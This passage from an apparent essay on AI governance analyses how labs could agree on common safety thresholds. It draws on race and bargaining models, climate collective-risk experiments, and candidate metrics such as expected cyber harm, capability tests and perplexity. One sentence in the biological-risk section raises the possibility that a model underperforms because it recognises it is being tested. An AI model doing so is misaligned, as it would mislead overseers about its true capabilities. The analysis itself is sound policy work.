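Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, describe a similar problem among people who all want what is best for everyone. Their estimates of an initiative's value differ only because of random error, and each person goes ahead if their estimate is above zero. Whether the initiative happens therefore depends on the highest estimate, which is usually too high. Auctions have the same problem, since the winner tends to be whoever most overrated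 the prize.

If *p* is the chance that one agent mistakes a harmful initiative for a good one, the chance that at least one of *N* agents does so is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*. In one of Bostrom and colleagues' cases, the initiative's true value is −1 and the agents' errors in estimating it follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. A single agent would go ahead by mistake about 16% of the time, while at least one of four agents would do so about half the time.

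The curse gives even the bold lab a reason to want a common rule, although in the 1.5% case a limit would only stop it from doing what it wanted. A more cautious rival could badly underestimate a risk and cause a catastrophe by going ahead with a project the bold lab would reject. Suppose each of the three labs has a 20% chance of wrongly judging a dangerous project safe. If their errors are independent, at least one lab will go ahead 48.8% of the time. If at least two labs had to approve the project, it would go ahead only 10.4% of the time. The improvement would be smaller if the labs relied on the same flawed tests and so tended to make the same mistakes.

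Bostrom and colleagues consider several remedies, including a majority vote. Agents can also pool their evidence, though they may still disagree after seeing it all. An agent deciding independently can correct for the unilateralist's curse by asking what the initiative is probably worth if everyone else has decided against it. Under one set of assumptions, each of four agents should go ahead only if its estimate is above 1, whereas if there were only one agent, an estimate above 0 would be enough.

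In 1974, American microbiologists set a precedent for holding off until the group has decided. They agreed to suspend research on recombinant DNA until they could discuss its safety together. The suspension lasted until the Asilomar conference in February 1975, where they agreed on guidelines for resuming the work.

A vote also requires deciding who should take part. If only those able to carry out the initiative can vote, the result may favour going ahead, because some people who thought it a bad idea will never have developed the ability. A vote among the leading AI labs would probably have this bias. Bostrom and colleagues also imagine five nations that could each alter the climate, of which four promise to accept the result of a vote and the fifth wants to vote but will go ahead regardless. They see a case for excluding the fifth, which would otherwise influence the others' decisions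 without giving up any freedom of its own.

The unilateralist's curse also applies when a single actor can block something good. If every lab had to approve every project, the most cautious lab would decide for everyone. Labs can avoid this by agreeing on a common limit in advance and letting each lab make its own decisions below it.

Bostrom and colleagues raise a historical objection to their own advice, which is that the world might have been worse off if people like Daniel Ellsberg had deferred to their colleagues. Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which revealed how badly the Vietnam War was going, although most others with access would presumably have voted against the leak. One reply is that people may remember the successes of lone dissenters better than their failures. Another is that earlier societies may already have discouraged independent action too much, so that some extra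 boldness did good. Neither reply shows that a majority of AI labs would usually be right, but an AI catastrophe would leave no chance to correct a bold lab's mistake.

### How a race wears down safety

The unilateralist's curse can arise among people who all want the same thing. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models what happens when teams also want to beat each other. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and some maximum *μ*, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety builds the AI first. It succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

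A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* measures the enmity between teams. At *e* = 0, a team doesn't care who wins, while at *e* = 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are *n* teams and none knows how capable any of them is, including itself. If a team cuts its safety by a small amount *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*μ*. Winning instead of losing is worth *s* × *e* to it. But the team would have won 1/*n* of the time anyway, and in those cases the cut only adds *ε* to the chance of disaster. The teams therefore keep cutting until the gain equals the cost:

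*s* × *e* / *μ* = 1/*n*, so *s* = *μ*/(*en*)

If this formula gives a number above 1, the teams choose full safety. With *μ* = 1 and full enmity, two teams choose *s* = 0.5 and five teams choose *s* = 0.2, so the chance of disaster is 50% with two teams and 80% with five. Halving the enmity removes the risk with two teams and reduces it to 60% with five.

Two equally careful teams each win half the time, whether they take full precautions or half, so neither improves its chances if both cut safety equally. At full enmity, each team's expected utility is 0.25 if they race and 0.5 if both take full precautions. Both teams maximise expected utility, so the danger would remain even if every developer had the same attitude to risk. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that teams could agree to move away from the level of safety that competition produces.

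Information about capabilities can make the race more dangerous. If two teams with full enmity and *μ* = 1 each know their own capability, the risk rises from 50% to about 67%, and it stays there if they also know each other's. This is because a team has more reason to cut safety when it knows it is weak and has to catch up, or when it leads and knows a rival is close behind. Labs that share their capability results without also agreeing on a limit could therefore increase the risk.

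AI companies seem to recognise that safety depends partly on what other companies do. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) quotes Anthropic describing safety as "a collective action problem", and cites Google DeepMind's view that its measures will protect society effectively only if all the relevant organisations provide similar protection. Anterola and colleagues argue that when one company adopts weaker or vaguer thresholds, others come under pressure to match it. A common minimum reduces that pressure, because outsiders can compare the companies' thresholds and notice when one is too lax.

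### Cheats, rivals and outsiders

A team that prefers an agreement to a race may still break the agreement. In the race model with two teams, full enmity and *μ* = 1, suppose one team takes full precautions as promised. The other does best by secretly cutting its safety to about 0.82. It then wins two-thirds of the time, and its expected utility rises from 0.5 to about 0.54, while the honest team's falls to about 0.33.

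Each lab's incentive to cheat depends on how much of the harm it counts. If one of the three labs goes back to a 4% risk while the other two stay at 1%, the joint risk roughly doubles to 5.9%. A risk-neutral lab that counts all the harm would then gain from cheating only if getting ahead were worth more than about 2.9 times as much as a full success. For a lab that counts only a tenth of the harm, the threshold falls to about 0.3 times. Inspections, penalties and promises that lapse when a rival breaks them can all make cheating less attractive.

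Some rivals may care less about safety than about who wins. Even at full enmity, when each team considers its rival's success as bad as a disaster, both teams in the race model gain from an agreement, provided neither knows who is stronger. If everyone knows, the stronger team wins with or without the agreement, and the agreement only makes its win safer. At full enmity, the weaker team gains nothing from that. It would lose from the agreement if it preferred a disaster to its rival's success, a case that Armstrong and colleagues leave aside.

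Amodei's answer to a version of this objection, according to the Los Angeles Times, is that slowing AI from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast" gives up relatively little strategic advantage. He compares this to Cold War treaties that capped the number of missiles but left each country with a deterrent. The comparison is more convincing for rivals who want to avoid falling behind than for a country that is already behind and hopes to overtake the leader, because a speed limit could preserve the leader's advantage.

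An agreement can also be worthwhile when some developers refuse to join. Suppose a fourth lab stays outside and keeps running a 4% risk. The joint risk is 15.1% if all four race and 6.9% if the other three adopt the limit. A risk-neutral member values the four-way race at −14.1 and the partial agreement at −6.3. The agreement would leave this member worse off than the race only if the outsider raised its risk above about 12%.

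This calculation leaves out what members might lose if the outsider overtook them. Someone who thinks an authoritarian state's victory would be almost as bad as a catastrophe could reasonably refuse to join an agreement that doesn't include that state. Sandra Wachter, a professor of technology and regulation at Oxford, told the Los Angeles Times that the necessary coordination between companies and governments was "highly unrealistic" in the current state of the world.

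Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, has a different objection, which is that the proposals would let a few powerful labs in one country agree on how fast AI should advance. The three-lab example doesn't address this objection because it includes only the gains to the labs that sign. A limit could benefit all of them and still be unfair to smaller competitors or to the public.

### Who gets the better terms

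Even when everyone gains from an agreement, risk attitudes can affect how the parties share the gains. In 1981 the economists Richard Kihlstrom, Alvin Roth and David Schmeidler showed that risk-averse bargainers usually do worse in several standard models of bargaining, including one from the mathematician John Nash. They represented risk aversion as a curved utility function.

In Nash's model, the two sides reach the agreement that maximises the product of their gains over no agreement. If two risk-neutral companies are dividing 100, they get 50 each. If one is instead risk-averse, with utility equal to the square root of what it receives, it gets only about 33. The cautious company values its first few units much more than later ones, so it will give up more to avoid the risk of leaving with nothing.

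The more cautious a lab is, the more it would give up for the 1% limit. The bold lab would accept the limit even if that made success worth up to 4.5 less to it than in the race, the neutral lab up to 8.8 less, and the cautious lab up to 16.9 less. A bold negotiator who knew this could insist that the cautious lab bear most of the cost, perhaps by doing the expensive safety research for everyone. A cautious company therefore has a reason to hide its caution, and a negotiator should be careful about trusting its answers on how much risk it would accept.

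In 1982 Roth and Uriel Rothblum found exceptions when the agreement itself risks leaving a party worse off than no agreement. Suppose two companies can take on a joint project with an even chance of success. If it succeeds, they divide 100, and if it fails, each loses 10. Two risk-neutral companies would again agree to 50 each. But if one company counts losses double, it would get 55 in Nash's model, because it needs a bigger reward to accept the chance of a loss.

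Which result applies to AI depends on what the parties fear most. A lab that mainly fears the race will badly want an agreement and may accept poor terms. But if it mainly fears that a rival will sign, cheat and overtake it, the agreement looks risky. The lab's caution may then help it win stricter inspections or another concession.

### Why round numbers help

When many limits would be better than no agreement, the parties still have to settle on one. In the three-lab example, every lab would prefer any common limit up to about 3.7% over the race, even if the limit halved the benefit. But the labs may disagree about which limit is best, and each can hold out for its favourite.

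The economist Thomas Schelling argued in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) that people often coordinate by choosing an option that stands out. He asked people where and when they would go to meet someone in New York if the two couldn't communicate. Many chose Grand Central Station, and nearly all chose noon. Each person only needed to expect the other to think of the same place and time, even if others were more convenient.

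Round numbers are often focal points, which are options people settle on because each expects the others to. A lab that proposes a 1.3% limit will probably have to explain why it shouldn't be 1.4%. People are less likely to propose small changes to a 1% limit, and once everyone expects the others to accept it, nobody gains much by holding out for a different number.

But a number can become a focal point for agreement without being safe. In 2009 governments agreed in Copenhagen to keep global warming below 2°C. Hurlstone, White and Newell (2025), in *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, point out that there is no scientific view that danger begins at 2°C. A year later, in Cancún, negotiators were discussing 1.5°C instead. A focal number depends on shared expectations, so a rival number can weaken it as soon as people take the rival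 seriously.

### Experiments on avoiding a shared catastrophe

In *The collective-risk social dilemma and the prevention of simulated dangerous climate change*, Milinski, Sommerfeld and colleagues (2008) studied whether groups manage to avoid a disaster that threatens all their members. They put students into groups of six and gave each student €40. In each of ten rounds, a student could pay €0, €2 or €4 into a shared account. If the group reached €120, the students kept whatever they hadn't paid in. If it didn't, they faced a known risk of losing it all.

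Five of the ten groups reached the target when the risk of loss was 90%, compared with one of ten at 50% and none at 10%. A student who paid a fair share of €20 would keep €20 if the group succeeded. If nobody in the group paid anything, each student would keep an average of €4 at the 90% risk, €20 at 50% and €36 at 10%. The groups facing a 10% risk were therefore sensible not to pursue the target, much like the lab that refused the limit because it thought the risks were tiny. At 90%, half the groups failed even though success would have left all their members much better off.

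The students in that experiment knew exactly how much they had to pay. In an experiment that Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg published in 2012, uncertainty about where the danger point lay made cooperation collapse, while uncertainty about how bad the catastrophe would be had little effect.

Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, then tested how much uncertainty a group could tolerate. They put 500 students at the University of Magdeburg into groups of ten. Each student could buy up to ten chips at €0.10 each and up to ten more at €1 each. Every chip bought paid €0.05 to each member of the group, but each member lost €15 if the group bought too few. Before buying, the students proposed a group target and pledged individual amounts, but neither was binding.

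| Chips needed to avoid catastrophe | Groups certain to avoid it, out of ten | Students who kept their pledges |
|---|---|---|
| 150 | 8 | 98% |
| Between 145 and 155 | 4 | 80% |
| Between 140 and 160 | 0 | 55% |
| Between 135 and 165 | 0 | 46% |
| Between 100 and 200 | 0 | 18% |

A simple calculation predicts the sharp change between the second and third rows. If the danger point could lie anywhere in a range of 10 chips, one more chip lowers the chance of catastrophe by a tenth, which saves the buyer €1.50 on average. An expensive chip costs €0.95 after its €0.05 return, so it is worth buying. If the range is 20 chips, the extra chip saves only €0.75 and isn't worth buying. The cutoff is a range of about 15.8 chips.

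The groups in the third row still had much to gain from cooperating. If all ten members had bought 16 chips, each would have finished €16 better off than if nobody had bought any. But each student could do even better by letting the others buy the last few chips.

Hurlstone and colleagues ran a similar experiment with 240 people at the University of Western Australia, who played in groups of six over ten rounds. With a known target of $120, the average chance of avoiding catastrophe was 90%. When the target could be anywhere from $0 to $240, it was 42%. This drop was smaller than in Barrett and Dannenberg's experiment, where students had only one chance to act.

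Some groups learned halfway through that the target lay between $108 and $132. Their average chance of avoiding catastrophe was 61%, although with only ten groups this improvement on 42% could have been luck. They mostly aimed for the midpoint of $120, which left a 50% risk. An extra $2 each would have raised the total to $132 and removed the risk, but only two of the ten groups reached it. A focal point in the middle of an uncertain range can distract people from the safer number at the top.

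These experiments are only a rough guide to what labs and states will do. The students played for small sums under rules they knew, and the same rules determined everyone's losses. None of them gained power by letting the others down. AI developers disagree about whether a danger point exists, let alone where it is. In the games, generous players can also make up for someone who pays nothing, whereas one reckless lab might cause a catastrophe however careful the others are. But companies and governments can negotiate for months and write binding contracts, which the students couldn't.

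Differences between the players may be less of an obstacle. *Communicating sentiment and outlook reverses inaction against collective risks* describes an experiment in which communication improved results even in culturally mixed groups. Players determined to free-ride didn't respond to it, but it helped the more cooperative players persevere when their group fell behind.

The difference between results with known and uncertain danger points is more likely to apply to AI agreements than any particular success rate is, because the experimenters changed the uncertainty and kept the rest of the game much the same. This difference suggests that fear of an AI catastrophe won't be enough to sustain an agreement while nobody knows which capability would cause one.

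Barrett and Dannenberg conclude that when the danger point is too uncertain to deter people, the parties need to add penalties. The Montreal Protocol on ozone-depleting chemicals did this by restricting trade with countries that didn't join. In the experiment, when the danger point lay somewhere within a 20-chip range, the last chip cost a student only €0.20 more than the student could expect to gain from buying it. A fine of slightly more than €0.20 for each missing chip would have made buying it worthwhile, and the group could have imposed the fine without knowing where the danger point was.

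## Choosing the quantity that the limit is set on

A fine for each missing chip would work in Barrett and Dannenberg's game because everyone can count chips. AI developers also need a quantity they can all measure before they can agree on a limit. The candidates range from the probability of a disaster to how well a model predicts text. If the limit is set on some of these quantities, a cautious party and a bold one have to argue openly about how much danger to accept, but they can agree to a limit on others without discussing that danger.

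### The probability of a stated harm

The most direct approach is to limit the probability of a specified harm, such as the 1% chance of catastrophe at which the risk-neutral company stops. Differences in caution are then easy to see, because parties who agree on the stakes but ask for different limits must have different attitudes to risk.

A probability limit means little until the parties decide what it covers. Koessler and colleagues point out that the parties have to specify which scenarios count, over what period and area, and how directly the AI system must have caused the harm. For rocket launches, the US once had separate limits of 30 in a million for explosive debris, toxic release and blast. It later replaced them with a combined limit of one in 10,000, roughly their sum. A limit of 1% per project would allow a company that carries out ten projects a 9.6% chance of catastrophe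 in total. A bold negotiator could therefore accept a strict-looking limit but weaken it by narrowing what it covers.

Nobody can yet check such a limit reliably, because estimates of AI risk depend mostly on models and expert judgement. Companies know what their systems can do, while governments hold the intelligence about possible attackers, so neither has all the relevant information. A company that must stay below a given probability also has a reason to produce low estimates. One remedy Koessler and colleagues mention is to have different people estimate each stage of a risk, which makes it harder for any one of them to skew the total estimate.

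Koessler and colleagues recommend basing most decisions on capability thresholds for now, and using risk thresholds as one of several considerations when setting them. A company could keep a capability threshold that seems too lax given the risk estimates if it had good reason to distrust those estimates. As estimates improve, risk thresholds could play a larger part. Writing down a risk threshold is useful even before then, because it stops a company from seeing an estimate first and then deciding that the risk is acceptable. Koessler and colleagues think regulators should ultimately set the risk threshold, since they have the most legitimate claim to decide what society will tolerate.

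### Expected harm

A limit on the probability of one stated harm ignores all the other harms a system might cause. Expected harm covers them by adding everything up. For each type of attack that AI makes easier, Anterola and colleagues multiply three numbers:

Expected harm per year = attempts per year × chance of success × harm per success

They then subtract the harm that would have happened without AI and add up the results for all types of attack. In their illustration, a company gives the public access to a model as capable as Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. These are three of the ten types of cyberattack they include:

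| Type of attack | Extra attempts per year | Chance of success | Harm per success | Expected harm per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing and account takeover | 16 million | 12% | $10,000 | $19.2 billion |
| Ransomware against large organisations | 5,000 | 60% | $4 million | $12 billion |
| Compromise on a national scale | 0.24 | 0.1% | $10 billion | $2.4 million |

The ten types add up to $67.9 billion a year. Anterola and colleagues chose most of the inputs themselves to show how the method works. They fitted these to an outside estimate that cybercrime already costs about $500 billion a year, with a range of $100 billion to $1 trillion. They also left out any help AI gives defenders. An auditor could check some of the inputs, such as how often a model succeeds in a simulated attack, but would have much less evidence for others, such as how many criminals would get past a company's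 identity checks.

The national-scale attack would succeed about once in 4,200 years, so it contributes almost nothing to the total. Even if a party gave it a hundred times its proper weight, the total would rise by only about $240 million. Nearly three-quarters of the total comes from high-volume crime such as phishing, email fraud and common malware.

A limit on expected harm builds in a risk-neutral attitude, so it isn't neutral between cautious and bold parties. Suppose one AI model is certain to enable 100 attacks a year that cost $10 million each, and another has a one in 1,000 chance each year of enabling a single attack that costs $1 trillion. Both have an expected harm of $1 billion a year, so any limit on expected harm either allows both models or stops both.

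Even if everyone agrees that each dollar of damage is equally bad, an actor with the risk function *r*(*x*) = *x*² would treat the trillion-dollar risk as equivalent to a certain loss of about $2 billion, while an actor with *r*(*x*) = √*x* would treat it as equivalent to a certain loss of about $500 million. If the limit is $1.5 billion, the cautious actor will want to stop the second model but not the first. Bargaining for a lower limit on expected harm can't achieve this, because any such limit that stops the second model also stops the first, so the cautious actor makes a concession by agreeing to measure expected harm.

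### Limits that tighten with the number killed

Regulators who limit deaths from accidents seldom rely on a single expected value. According to Koessler and colleagues, they more often set a maximum likelihood for each of several levels of severity. These limits can form a line on a chart that shows how often accidents may kill at least a given number of people.

The steepness of the line determines how much stricter the limit becomes for larger accidents. On the Dutch line, the permitted frequency falls with the square of the number killed, so ten times as many deaths must be a hundred times rarer. The British criterion falls more gently, roughly in proportion to the number killed. If both lines allowed an accident that killed ten or more people once in 100,000 years, they would continue like this:

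| People killed | Falls with the square of deaths | Falls in proportion to deaths |
|---|---|---|
| 10 or more | 1 in 100,000 per year | 1 in 100,000 per year |
| 100 or more | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 1 million |
| 1,000 or more | 1 in 1 billion | 1 in 10 million |

Suppose a chemical plant has a one in 100,000 chance each year of an accident that kills ten people, which only just meets both limits. A second plant has a one in 100 million chance each year of an accident that kills 1,000. It meets the proportional limit but exceeds the square-law limit by a factor of ten. A regulator who looked only at expected deaths would still prefer the second plant, because its expected number of deaths is a tenth of the first plant's.

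A steep line therefore shows that its supporters are especially wary of large accidents, but not why. The reason could be their attitude to risk, if they give unlikely disasters extra weight. It could also be their view of the stakes, if they think that losing 1,000 people at once is far more than a hundred times as bad as losing ten, perhaps because it could destroy a whole town. A risk-neutral actor who measured harm by the square of the number killed would choose the same square-law line, so negotiators would still need to ask about stakes and risk attitude separately.

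Existing limits on large accidents vary widely. Koessler and colleagues cite a survey in which the acceptable frequency of an accident killing 1,000 people ranged from one in a million per year, in a British limit for transporting dangerous substances, to one in 100 billion per year, in a Swiss limit for fixed installations and tunnels. By contrast, many regulators use the same limit of one in a million per year for the death of an individual. Regulators often copy each other's numbers, so this agreement may not mean much. The British and Swiss limits also cover different activities, which may explain some of the gap between them. Still, the pattern is what we would expect if people differ more over rare disasters than over everyday dangers.

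Neither line can be extended to AI unchanged, because no developer could show that its system met the limit either line would set for eight billion deaths. The proportional line in the example would allow a chance of one in 80 trillion per year, and the square-law line would allow one in 64 billion trillion.

### What an AI system can do

Outside testers can often measure what a system can do, even when nobody can say how likely it is to cause a disaster. Anterola and colleagues compared how three companies had described their thresholds for cyberattacks:

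| Company and date of policy | Threshold for cyberattacks |
|---|---|
| Anthropic, February 2026 | None. An earlier version had called the right threshold unclear, and this one dropped the category |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Enough help with high-impact attacks to cause additional expected harm "at severe scale" |
| OpenAI, April 2025, "High" | Automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or finding and exploiting useful vulnerabilities |
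| OpenAI, April 2025, "Critical" | Finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or planning and carrying out new kinds of attack from a general goal |

Google DeepMind's threshold is based on harm and OpenAI's thresholds are based on ability, so the same model could cross OpenAI's "High" threshold without crossing Google DeepMind's. Two models illustrated the effect of such differences in April 2026, when they attempted a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed the attack in two of ten attempts, and Anthropic's Mythos Preview in six of ten. OpenAI classified GPT-5.5 as "High" and introduced the corresponding safeguards. Anthropic's policy did not require a response to Mythos Preview's stronger result, so any precautions the company took were voluntary.

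Anterola and colleagues propose, as a common minimum, that developers be required to strengthen their safeguards once a model can complete the whole simulated attack at all. No model released before 2026 had done so. Zero is a focal point in Schelling's sense, and a developer would find it harder to dispute the difference between never succeeding and sometimes succeeding than the choice of, say, a 5% success rate.

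The floor still depends on how the test is run. Models complete more steps when they can process more text, so Anterola and colleagues fix the budget at 100 million tokens (the small pieces of text that a language model reads and writes). The number of attempts matters too. A model that succeeds 5% of the time would fail all of ten independent attempts about 60% of the time, and all of thirty about 21% of the time. The choice of how many attempts to run therefore affects how often a dangerous model may go undetected.

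Anterola and colleagues also want to avoid acting on a single lucky success, so they would apply the floor only when the lower end of a confidence interval for the success rate is above zero. But the Clopper–Pearson interval they name has a lower end above zero whenever a model succeeds even once. For one success in ten attempts, it is about 0.25%. To get the protection they want, they would have to require at least two successes or require the lower end to be above some positive number.

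The proposed floor also doesn't follow from their calculation of expected harm. By their figures, public access to a model that never completed the simulated attack would still add about $49.9 billion a year in expected harm, mostly through simpler crimes. That is nearly 50 times the $1 billion reference point they take from a Californian law. Anterola and colleagues say the floor would stand even if the dollar figures changed, because it marks a new level of ability.

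A capability limit hides differences in attitudes to risk, because companies can agree to it without saying how much harm they would accept. A cautious company might sign because it thinks any model with the specified capability is too dangerous to release, while one more willing to take risks might sign because it expects the required safeguards to be cheap. This makes the limit easier to agree on, but the companies may disagree later when they decide which safeguards are good enough.

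### Why there is no biological floor yet

The companies' lower thresholds for biological weapons are more alike than their cyber thresholds. All three concern significant help to people with limited expertise or resources. But Anterola and colleagues conclude that nobody can yet justify a common number.

The formula requires the number of attempts, the chance of success and the harm per success. For cyberattacks, researchers can estimate these from crime surveys, breach reports and simulated attacks. Sophisticated biological attacks are so rare that there is almost no data on them. Experts can still supply estimates, but there are too few past attacks to check whether those estimates are accurate.

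The available tests don't fill the gap either. Anterola and colleagues could not find one that covers the whole process from planning to release, is still hard enough to distinguish between leading models, and has been validated by more than one company. The best models score about 52% on a virology test on which experts average about 22%, but the test covers only part of the process. In Anthropic's own trials, which cover more of it, Claude Opus 4 multiplied people's scores by 1.82 and Claude Opus 4.5 by 1.97, just short of the factor of 2 that Anthropic had set in advance as a warning sign. Anthropic then judged Claude Opus 4.6 slightly less helpful than Opus 4.5. The trials were small and came without confidence intervals, so these differences may be noise. A model might also underperform because it recognises that it is being tested.

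Higher scores at one stage of an attack may not make it much more likely to succeed. Suppose AI raises the chance of producing a workable plan from 50% to 100%, but the practical stages that follow succeed only once in 10,000 attempts. The overall chance of success doubles from one in 20,000 to one in 10,000. A rule triggered by any doubling would apply, even though an attack would still almost certainly fail. Anterola and colleagues would therefore count only improvements at the practical stages, which are the hardest. This prevents gains at easier stages from triggering the rule, but a doubling could still be a large or small increase in danger. Koessler and colleagues recommend stating increases in absolute terms because a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks means far more deaths than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks.

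Once better estimates exist, Anterola and colleagues would run many simulations based on the experts' ranges. The floor would apply if the 90th percentile of the results was above the agreed level, meaning that at least a tenth of the simulations exceeded it. Someone less troubled by unknown odds might prefer the median, which would require half of the simulations to exceed the level. Choosing a percentile would make the parties' differences over unknown odds explicit and let them negotiate those differences separately.

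### The pace of progress

Some companies also have thresholds for AI that automates AI research. Such automation could make every other danger arrive sooner, but there is no particular victim or type of attack for which to calculate expected harm. The companies define these thresholds by the speed of progress instead. Anthropic uses twice the rate expected without significant help from AI. OpenAI uses a generation of improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. Google DeepMind uses "substantially accelerating" progress.

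Anterola and colleagues propose a common threshold of at least five times the earlier trend for at least three months. They derive it by counting extra progress. Doubling the rate for a year produces one extra year of progress, and so does five times the rate for three months, because (5 − 1) × ¼ = 1. They regard OpenAI's version as the less demanding of the two because it requires a sharper acceleration, and they use it for the floor.

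Progress is measured with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. On Anthropic's version of the index, Mythos Preview scored 161, while Claude Opus 4.5, released 134 days earlier, scored 145. The 16-point gain works out to 43.6 points a year, compared with 16.4 points a year between two earlier Claude models. Progress was therefore about 2.7 times as fast as before, well short of five times. Over the 134 days, this amounted to about 0.6 of a year of extra progress at the earlier rate.

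Under this rule, progress at three times the trend for six months would not cross the threshold, even though it also produces one extra year of progress, since (3 − 1) × ½ = 1. Progress at 4.9 times the trend would not cross it either, however long it lasted. A limit on total extra progress would catch both cases.

Outsiders can check the pace of progress fairly easily if they have test scores and release dates. However, a company could delay a release to make its progress look slower, and the scores for Mythos Preview depended on Anthropic's own selection of tests. Another weakness is that the rule measures how fast a company improved before it had the new model to help with research, so progress may already be speeding up further by the time a model crosses the threshold.

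This rule includes no probability and no amount of harm, so it reveals almost nothing about attitudes to risk. The number five comes from wording that OpenAI had already accepted. A more cautious company could sign because it would remain free to stop sooner.

### How well a model predicts text

Developers train a language model to predict the next token in a huge collection of text. Perplexity measures how well the model does this, and lower perplexity means better predictions. A perplexity of 2 means that the next token is, on average, as uncertain as the result of a fair coin toss. Researchers often report the logarithm of perplexity, which is called the training loss when measured on training text.

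In his essay for OpenAI in November 2026, Pachocki proposed common limits based on perplexity and other measurements. He published values for OpenAI's own models, measured on text kept out of their training:

| Log-perplexity | Typical probability given to the correct token | Abilities Pachocki associates with it |
|---|---|---|
| About 0.99 (GPT-3.5) | 37% | Fluent conversation |
| About 0.91 (GPT-4) | 40% | Useful step-by-step reasoning |
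| About 0.76 | 47% | Groundbreaking results in mathematics |
| About 0.68 to 0.70 | 50% | Unknown, but he expects further "transformative" ones |

The probabilities in the middle column assume the usual natural logarithms. They look close together, but Pachocki argues for perplexity on the grounds that small improvements in prediction have repeatedly led to surprising new abilities. He also thinks perplexity will stay informative as other tests become too easy. He is especially concerned that AI could soon contribute to research on this first stage of training, and thinks a rush of advances is conceivable as early as 2027.

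He concedes four problems:

- Developers train and test their models on different text, which makes their scores hard to compare.
- Perplexity doesn't correspond to any task that people care about.
- It misses improvements made after the first stage of training. Step-by-step reasoning greatly increases what a model can do without lowering its perplexity.
- Nobody knows the lowest score that is possible. As models approach it, smaller gains in perplexity will correspond to larger gains in ability.

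Outsiders can't check OpenAI's figures because Pachocki measured them on the company's internal code. To compare companies, an inspector would need access to their models and a body of text that none of them had trained on.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, welcomes OpenAI's perplexity figures but thinks perplexity is "missing at least half the picture". GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar scores although OpenAI released them almost three years apart. Most of the company's progress in between came from improving how models reason and training them further after the first stage. A limit on perplexity alone would therefore have allowed almost all of that progress.

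Mowshowitz also says the figures may not be adjusted for a change in how OpenAI's models divide text into tokens, which would affect their scores. The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of OpenAI's graph is partly a result of how the company measured it. Mowshowitz doubts this but doesn't rule it out. He also relays a more favourable view from Ajeya Cotra of METR, who called perplexity a natural metric to "create limits around". Another METR researcher thought limiting perplexity was much better than limiting the computing power used in training, because developers keep getting more from the same amount of computing.

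A perplexity limit would be precise, but the parties couldn't tell from it how much danger they were accepting. Mowshowitz quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky as saying that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which score, and Pachocki also admits that these abilities were not foreseeable. If two parties asked for limits of 0.75 and 0.70, nobody could tell from the numbers alone whether they disagreed about what lies between those scores or one of them disliked unknown odds more. Such a limit could still work if inspectors could measure perplexity reliably, because the parties could then penalise anyone who went past the agreed score, much like the fine for missing chips.

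On 30 November, after Pachocki's essay, OpenAI published a post by Sam Altman, its chief executive, and Greg Brockman, its president, who want to limit AI's abilities relative to people's. Perplexity alone couldn't set this limit, because perplexity scores don't compare AI with people. According to News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026), OpenAI wants to use perplexity alongside other evaluations, and to base the first threshold on whether developers can reliably monitor a model's behaviour. The limits could change as safeguards improve and people become more capable.

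The post gives no number. A rule that developers must prove they can monitor a model would restrict them even without a perplexity score, so Stephen Downes, who writes about online learning, went too far when he commented the next day that OpenAI's proposal was a fancy way of saying there are no limits. But until the parties agree on a number or a test, each can imagine a limit that suits its own attitude to risk.

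### What experts want from a threshold

Experts had agreed on some features of a good threshold two years earlier. *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey that researchers at Oxford, the OECD and the Centre for the Governance of AI ran in September and October 2024. They invited 379 experts, of whom 166 took part. The experts rated up to 98 statements on a scale from −2 (strong disagreement) to +2 (strong agreement).

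| Statement | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Outsiders should be able to verify thresholds | 1.56 |
| Conflicts of interest can influence how thresholds are set | 1.54 |
| Governments should be able to enforce thresholds | 1.46 |
| Risk thresholds should inform decisions about release | 1.22 |
| Thresholds should be internationally harmonised | 1.14 |
| Risk thresholds should help set capability thresholds | 0.56 |
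| Exceeding a risk threshold should strictly rule out release | 0.00 |
| There should be a single threshold for unacceptable risk | −0.67 |
| AI companies alone should set thresholds | −1.43 |

The experts wanted thresholds that outsiders can verify, which favours capabilities and the pace of progress over probabilities. But they also wanted estimates of risk to inform decisions about release, even though they strongly agreed that reliable methods for producing them are lacking. That may be why they were neutral about turning those estimates into a strict rule. They opposed a single risk threshold, which fits with their support for separate thresholds for different harms, such as deaths and economic damage.

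Respondents disagreed most about whether to define some thresholds by the computing power used in training, and next most about whether capability thresholds should determine when development pauses. The second idea got only mild support, with an average rating of 0.50. Support was stronger, at 0.83, for pausing when a company has crossed a capability threshold and can't put adequate safeguards in place.

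People who worked in the private sector also differed from the rest on whether companies should derive capability thresholds from risk thresholds, as Koessler and colleagues recommend. Their average rating was −0.08, compared with 0.70 for everyone else. This may be because companies would rather not state how much risk they accept, or because these respondents have less faith in the estimates. Only about a fifth of respondents worked in the private sector, so their average comes from a few dozen people at most.

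Schuett and colleagues acknowledge that asking so many questions about thresholds may have implied that thresholds are desirable. They also asked how thresholds should work, not how much risk is acceptable, so the experts could agree that a limit should be verifiable and enforceable while holding very different views about where to set it.

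## How aviation, food trade, nuclear power and climate policy set common limits

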